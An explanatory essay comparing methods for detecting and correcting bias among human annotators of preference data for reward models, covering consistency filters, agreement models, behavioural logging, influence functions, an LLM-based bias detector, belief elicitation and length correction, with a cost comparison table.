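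The best-known result on filtering by consistency does not come from repeated questions. It comes from PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts once each. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if the prompts were a random selection from all those she rated

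A low value means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme alike. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so prompts on the same theme often deserve different ratings. An annotator who rates a worried question about self-harm differently from a request for a method will look less consistent than one who gives every prompt on the subject a 90.

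The filter reportedly changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which also looks too high. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to count both. Drawing only from a random half of the annotators would also change some borderline verdicts.

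Fourteen traits, including age, education, politics and three psychological factors, explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 annotators. Self-rated bias was not one of the traits, but the result suggests that developers will have to test annotators, rather than rely on questionnaires, to find out how consistent they are.

### Do annotators agree with one another?

The usual alternative is to compare each annotator with the others. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model, described earlier, does this using only the labels. It works well when annotators make independent mistakes, because annotators who agree are then usually right.

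A shared bias breaks this logic, because the mistakes coincide as well. Suppose that nearly all the annotators have a length bias of 0.8 and that one response in each pair is better by 0.4, with the longer response better in half the pairs. The biased annotators pick the longer response 77% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. With enough labels on each pair, the longer response wins every vote, and the model takes "longer" to be the correct answer throughout. The estimates for the two kinds of annotator are then:

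| | Picks the better response | Picks the longer response, which the model counts as correct | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator with the shared bias | 58% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Annotator with no length bias | 60% | 50% | 0 |

The model gives no weight to the most accurate person on the project. Relabelling the options as "longer" and "shorter" would not solve this, because you can't tell from ordinary labels how much of a lean shared by annotators is bias.

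Agreement-based methods also have practical limits. Rzeszotarski and Kittur point out in *Instrumenting the Crowd* that they need several people to judge each item, may fail when many answers are valid, and may be open to gaming. For example, an annotator who knows that her colleagues like long answers can raise her weight by always choosing the longer one.

Disagreement can also reflect values. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. Li and colleagues argue that developers should model such differences instead of averaging them away. The traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, since most of it came from the prompts. But a method based on agreement would still count these systematic differences as errors.

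### How annotators work

Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed in 2011 that employers look at how people work as well as at their answers. Their software recorded clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one illustration, a lazy worker asked to tag an image types two tags without a pause, while a diligent worker scrolls back to the image before typing the second tag.

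They tested the idea on three tasks: picking nouns from a list, tagging images and answering questions about a text. Much of the work was careless. In the noun task, workers classified 83% of the words correctly on average, but a blank form would have scored 73%. The researchers concluded that behavioural records alone can predict the quality of the work, and that a prediction model built on one task also works on related ones.

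For preference labels, such records might identify annotators who never scroll to the end of the longer response. The records are less useful against bias, because someone who reads both responses closely but mistakes padding for thoroughness leaves a record of careful work. Annotators who know about the logging can also imitate care by waiting. Rzeszotarski and Kittur made this slightly harder by merging repeated scrolling into a single event. They also asked workers to opt in, because the logs can contain private information.

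### Which labels do the damage?

A developer with a small set of trusted labels can estimate which of the other labels pull the reward model away from it. The tool for this is an influence function. For each label in the training data, it estimates how the model's error on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the error on the trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's penalty)

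A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise an error fastest. H describes how quickly the gradient of the training penalty changes as the parameters change, and multiplying the label's gradient by the inverse of H converts it into the shift the label would cause in the trained model. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

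*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* tests this on length bias, using 15,000 labels from Anthropic-HH. The researchers reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, then looked for the altered ones using a trusted set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. A randomly chosen altered label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 80% of the time. The figure was 71% for sycophancy, and around 60% for the other statistical methods they tried. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The figure dropped to 62% with pairs from another dataset.

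The researchers then applied the method to the original labels and had people recheck the 100 with the worst scores, along with 100 chosen at random:

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worst scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random labels | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flagged labels were much worse than average, but not bad enough to correct automatically, because reversing all 100 would fix 47 and spoil 38. The trusted set may explain many of the false alarms. Its preferred response was always short, so a reward model that scored short responses higher would do very well on it, and any label favouring a long response could look harmful, even if it was correct.

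The method is therefore better for choosing which labels to recheck than for setting weights. Annotators don't have to do any extra work, but someone has to assemble the trusted set, and processing 100,000 labels took about 11 hours of computing. A developer could weight each annotator by the average score of their labels, but the experiments scored only individual labels.

Influence scores might also help annotators improve. In a simulation from the same research, a non-expert labeller weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently from an expert. Adjusting the non-expert's priorities according to the influence scores raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. Real annotators would have to work out from examples what to change, which the simulation did not test.

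### A language model that looks for bias

Horter and colleagues also work label by label, but use a language model to judge whether each choice reflects a cognitive bias. Its estimate, D, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the rationality parameter for that label:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ (theta) is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A label with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05, so in practice the weighting comes close to either keeping a label or ignoring it.

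The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions written to provoke well-known biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 about 29 biases, after the researchers removed stereotyping. No annotators took part. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer with a biased one and generated labels that favoured the biased answer in a chosen proportion of cases. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, which had answered 42.4% of the CogBias test questions correctly beforehand. Afterwards, its accuracy was:

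| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the bias detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These gains are large, and the trained model did about as well as before on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of truthfulness. On BRU, with three biased labels for each unbiased one, accuracy was 49.2% with the detector and about 10% without it. That was 8.3 points better than before training, but the test had only 21 questions and the improvement was not statistically significant.

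In a further test on BRU, the researchers set β according to how likely the question was to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the label favoured, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. A low β for the whole question discounts the labels that resist the bias along with those that reflect it, and a single weight per annotator has the same problem.

The gains depended on whether the detector could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. For some types, the detector tended to call the unbiased answer biased. The researchers found these types using 20 examples of each with known answers, then reversed the detector's scores for them. They could do this because each question tested one named bias, a label that ordinary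 preference pairs don't come with.

Length would probably be a harder test than the gambler's fallacy. A language model with some knowledge of probability theory can solve the gambler's fallacy question and mark the wrong answer as biased. Deciding whether a long answer is padded requires the same judgement that annotators get wrong, and a model can get it wrong too. In *Judging the Judges*, for example, Llama leaned towards padded answers. A detector with the same bias would leave the biased labels at full weight.

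### What would other people choose?

People tend to notice bias more easily in others than in themselves, so a developer could ask annotators how others would judge an item. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) tested this method in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, using two experiments with American Democrats and Republicans.

The first had 1,260 participants. They read short statements on controversial topics and rated how far each one counted as an argument, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). The instructions defined an argument, and all the statements met the definition, but people were readier to recognise arguments for their own side. Participants then gave a range for the average rating by a group of about 1,000 people, half from each party. Taking the midpoint of each range, the medians were:

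| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic arguments: own rating | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Democratic arguments: expected average | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Republican arguments: own rating | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Republican arguments: expected average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The gap between the parties almost disappeared. Half the participants could earn a bonus for giving a narrow range that contained the true average, but the bonus made no notable difference, so a developer might not have to pay extra for accuracy.

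The parties agreed in their expectations, but they were wrong. The average rating of the Democratic arguments was about 0.67, while the expected average was about 0.58. Republicans' expectations were further from the actual average than their own ratings were, which suggests that people shifted their expectations towards the middle of the scale as well as correcting for their own side.

In the second experiment, the 330 participants gave different answers for each party when asked about them separately, so they were not simply guessing the middle. But they exaggerated how partisan the parties were. Their errors did not cancel out, so adding participants could not remove them. Random differences between people's own ratings do average out, and with 19 or more annotators per item, own ratings were at least as close to the overall average as expectations were. Jakobsen and colleagues see the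 method as valuable for projects with fewer annotators, and most projects use far fewer than 19.

For preference labels, this approach could reduce differences between known groups of annotators, but it would not remove a shared length bias. If most people choose the padded answer, an annotator who correctly predicts their choice will name that answer, even if she prefers the concise one.

Comparing predictions with actual choices might do better. Suppose 40% of annotators choose the short response, but on average they expected only 30% to do so. The short response is more popular than predicted, which could mean that annotators expected length to sway their colleagues but were impressed by the short response themselves. Prelec's truth serum uses this comparison to score people, and here it would score the responses. But if annotators exaggerate their colleagues' bias, as the partisans did,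 the rule will favour short responses that are worse. For example, if 23% choose the short response when the longer one is better, and annotators expected only 15% to do so, the short response is still more popular than predicted.

### Correcting the score instead of the people

If the developer knows which feature causes the bias, they may not need to weight annotators at all. They can estimate the average γ from probe pairs, hold it fixed while training the reward model, then use only the quality score. For instance, if 60% of annotators choose the longer response, the log-odds in its favour are 0.4. Subtracting an average pull of 0.8 leaves −0.4, so the reward model learns that the shorter response is better.

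Having each of 100 annotators judge ten probe pairs is enough for this. At 50 cents a judgement, that costs $500, however many ordinary labels the project collects.

One version of feature correction uses separate ratings instead of a single choice. For HelpSteer2, the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, people rated responses on several qualities. The influence-function researchers combined four of these ratings with weights that the HelpSteer2 team had used for RewardBench, a test for reward models:

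score = 1.04 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

If two responses differ only by three points of verbosity, the shorter one scores 0.99 higher, almost as much as it would gain from an extra point of correctness. This strong penalty comes from performance on a benchmark, not from a measurement of how much length sways the raters. The score will therefore favour short answers too much if the benchmark does.

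A correction based on probe pairs can also go wrong if it treats every longer response alike, whether the response has one extra sentence or four extra paragraphs. A developer could instead count how many times the length doubles, so a response four times as long counts as 2, but would then have to check that the pull grows at that rate. The pull may also vary by topic. If it is 0.8 on general questions but only 0.2 on code, a uniform correction of 0.8 makes short code answers look 0.6 better than they are.

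Length is easy to measure, but correcting for flattery requires something that can recognise it, probably a language model that makes errors of its own. Developers also can't correct for a feature they haven't thought of.

This approach lets the developer publish the correction without exposing anyone. Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), argue that builders of data-driven systems should measure bias and show it to users, instead of always removing it, so that users can decide whether to adjust for it. A reward model with a separate length term could give users that choice. Someone who wants thorough answers could leave the term in, and the developer would not have to decide which annotators deserve less influence.

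### How the methods compare

Trusted labels, probe pairs and a bias detector all add information from outside the annotators' ordinary choices, so methods that use them can detect a bias the annotators share. The costs below assume 50 cents per judgement.

| Basis for weights or corrections | Needs correct answers? | Detects shared bias? | Cost per annotator | Open to gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
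| Self-rating | No | Not reliably | A few minutes, once | Yes, by claiming low bias |
| Individual score on probe pairs | Needs pairs of equal quality | Yes | About $20 for 40 pairs | Only if annotators recognise the pairs |
| Consistency on repeats | No | Only order bias, if the order is reversed | About $10 for 20 repeats | Yes, by following a simple rule |
| Agreement with colleagues | No | No | Nothing, if several people already label each pair | Yes, by guessing the majority |
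| Behavioural records | Some checked work | No | Almost nothing | Yes, by imitating care |
| Influence functions | A trusted set of 50 pairs or more | Yes, if the set is free of the bias | Computing only | Difficult |
| Bias detector for each label | A few examples per bias | Yes, if the detector doesn't share it | Two model queries per label | Difficult |
| Asking what others would choose | No | Only by comparison with actual choices | An extra question per item | Possible, but with little to gain |
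| Correcting for the feature | Needs pairs of equal quality | Yes, for a named feature | About $5 for ten pairs | Only if annotators recognise the pairs |

For a known feature such as length, the correction is the strongest option because it takes little effort, addresses the bias that annotators share and keeps everyone's labels. Repeats and behavioural records are better for finding people who answer carelessly. They can be used alongside a correction for length, which doesn't address random answers.

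### Where a self-rating could still help

Most of these methods need choices to compare, repeats or a reward model to examine, and a new project has none of these before its first label. A self-rating could serve as a starting value, but even at a validity of 0.3 it is only as informative as about five probe pairs, so its advantage wouldn't last beyond the first hour of testing.

Self-ratings could be more useful for deciding what to test. A developer can't write probe pairs for every possible bias. If many annotators say that confident wording or neat formatting tempts them, the developer can test those features first. This works even if annotators don't know how they differ from one another, as long as some of them have noticed a real temptation. The probe pairs will reveal any false alarms. But a bias that nobody mentions may still exist, especially one that is hard to notice, like order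 bias.

The developer should therefore also examine the task itself. In the same proceedings, Draws, Rieger and colleagues offer a checklist of 12 questions, each about a different bias that could affect crowd workers. The questions include whether workers might favour items they like, whether they can see other people's evaluations, and whether some information stands out for irrelevant reasons. A developer who considered the last question would test the effect of bold text and bullet points, even if annotators didn't admit to liking them.

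The questionnaire might also make annotators more careful. Reading that some people choose padded answers could prompt someone to check for padding, even if her rating of herself is wrong. The closest evidence is from Scopelliti and colleagues, who tested a written warning that seemed to help people with low blind spot scores more than others. Rating oneself is a weaker prompt than reading an article about an error, and the effect might fade over thousands of labels. A developer could test for the effect by giving the questionnaire to a random half of new annotators and comparing the two halves on probe pairs. If it reduced bias, it would be worth using even if the developer never looked at the answers.
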